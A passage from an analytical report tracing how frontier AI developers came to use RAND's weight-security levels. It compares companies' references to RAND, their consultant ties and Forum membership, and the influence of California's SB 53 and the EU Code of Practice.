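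The test is much less informative about later decisions. Every source in the table except the Task Force was available by February 2025, when Google DeepMind adopted the numbered levels, and all of them were available by February 2026, when Anthropic recommended SL4 to the industry. Jarrah Bloomfield, whom Google DeepMind thanked for contributing to its first framework, may also have joined Anthropic by then, since the SL5 Task Force's draft of March 2026 lists him there. He could have brought knowledge of how Google DeepMind used RAND's levels, but RAND's final report had already been on Anthropic's own list of guidance for sixteen months when Anthropic made its recommendation.

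### Developers that do not name RAND

If a channel spread the levels, companies exposed to it should use them more often than other companies. The next table compares eight developers. Entries marked "not in quoted passages" rely on METR's December 2025 collection of policy excerpts. That collection leaves out Anthropic's reference to RAND, so it may leave out others.

| Developer | Refers to RAND on weight security | Known consultant to RAND | Member of the Forum | Named staff in the SL5 draft |
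|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Google | Former staff only |
| Magic | Yes | None known | No | No |
| OpenAI | Not in quoted passages | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Not in quoted passages | None known | Yes | No |
| Meta | Not in quoted passages | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Not in quoted passages | None known | Yes | No |
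| G42 | Not in quoted passages | None known | No | No |

Forum membership does not distinguish the two groups. OpenAI and Microsoft had the same opportunity as Anthropic and Google to hear about the levels there, and Magic refers to RAND without being a member. The Task Force does not distinguish them either, as OpenAI's case shows.

Consultation fits a little better. Both companies with a confirmed consultant refer to RAND, but the pattern would weaken if RAND also consulted Jade Leung and Chris Rohlf while they worked at OpenAI and Meta. Consultation also doesn't explain Magic, as far as anyone outside RAND knows. With only eight companies, one newly identified consultant could change the result.

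Direct reading has a different weakness. All eight developers had equal access to RAND's report, so the reason three of them refer to it and the others apparently do not must lie with the companies themselves. RAND says that securing copies of a model has no value once its weights are public, so a developer that expects to publish its weights, as Meta's framework allows, has less use for the levels. G42 had its own numbered tiers and may have seen no need for a second set. OpenAI's policy lists types of security practice without tying them to particular attackers.

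Microsoft may belong in the other group, because its security goal closely resembles SL3. If Microsoft or others drew on RAND and then used general wording, as Anthropic did in 2024, RAND's influence is wider than the table shows.

### Official demand

Governments have given developers another reason to describe their security in terms that outsiders recognise. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework links to Anthropic's account of how it complies with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders. The same version of the framework extends Google DeepMind's security goals to unauthorised modification and introduces SL2+, which adds measures against insiders. The company does not attribute these changes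 to the law, but they match its requirements closely enough to make the law a serious alternative to Nevo's criticism as the reason for SL2+. The law does not mention RAND, so it could have changed the company's commitments without supplying the terms used to describe them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a more direct cause for later adopters. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A draft from March 2025 set RAND's SL3 goal, or an equivalent, as the minimum for protecting the weights of the most capable models. The final code of July 2025 asks companies to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. These are the same attackers that define SL3. Drafting began in the autumn of 2024, too late to explain the first references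 by Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also did not simply adopt the draft's minimum later, since it kept SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks in September 2025. But a company writing its first framework in 2025 could have taken SL3 from the draft code, or from METR's sample policy based on it, without reading RAND's report.

### What developers have said about their choices

No developer's security chief appears to have explained publicly why the company adopted or declined RAND's levels. Jason Clinton of Anthropic came closest in his December 2023 interview with VentureBeat, when he said that new computing clusters and chips arrived so quickly that "what was true a month ago has completely changed". This would be a good reason to avoid a fixed list of controls, but Clinton was talking about hiring security engineers.

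Anthropic has continued to use its own labels in public. When it released Claude Opus 4, its *Activating ASL-3 protections* described the new security as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". By then the company had spent more than a year and a half explaining ASL-3 to its staff, customers and critics, and switching to RAND's numbers would have meant explaining a new set of labels. Switching would also have drawn attention to the insiders whom Anthropic had just excluded from ASL-3's scope.

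Google DeepMind says its yearly reviews of the framework may draw on published research and on "information shared through industry forums". It does not specify which forums or whether the information concerns security, so the Frontier Model Forum could have influenced later versions.

In 2024, Anthropic credited conversations through the Frontier Model Forum with helping it decide which dangerous capabilities to prioritise. If the Forum had given it important help with weight security, Anthropic would probably have mentioned that too.
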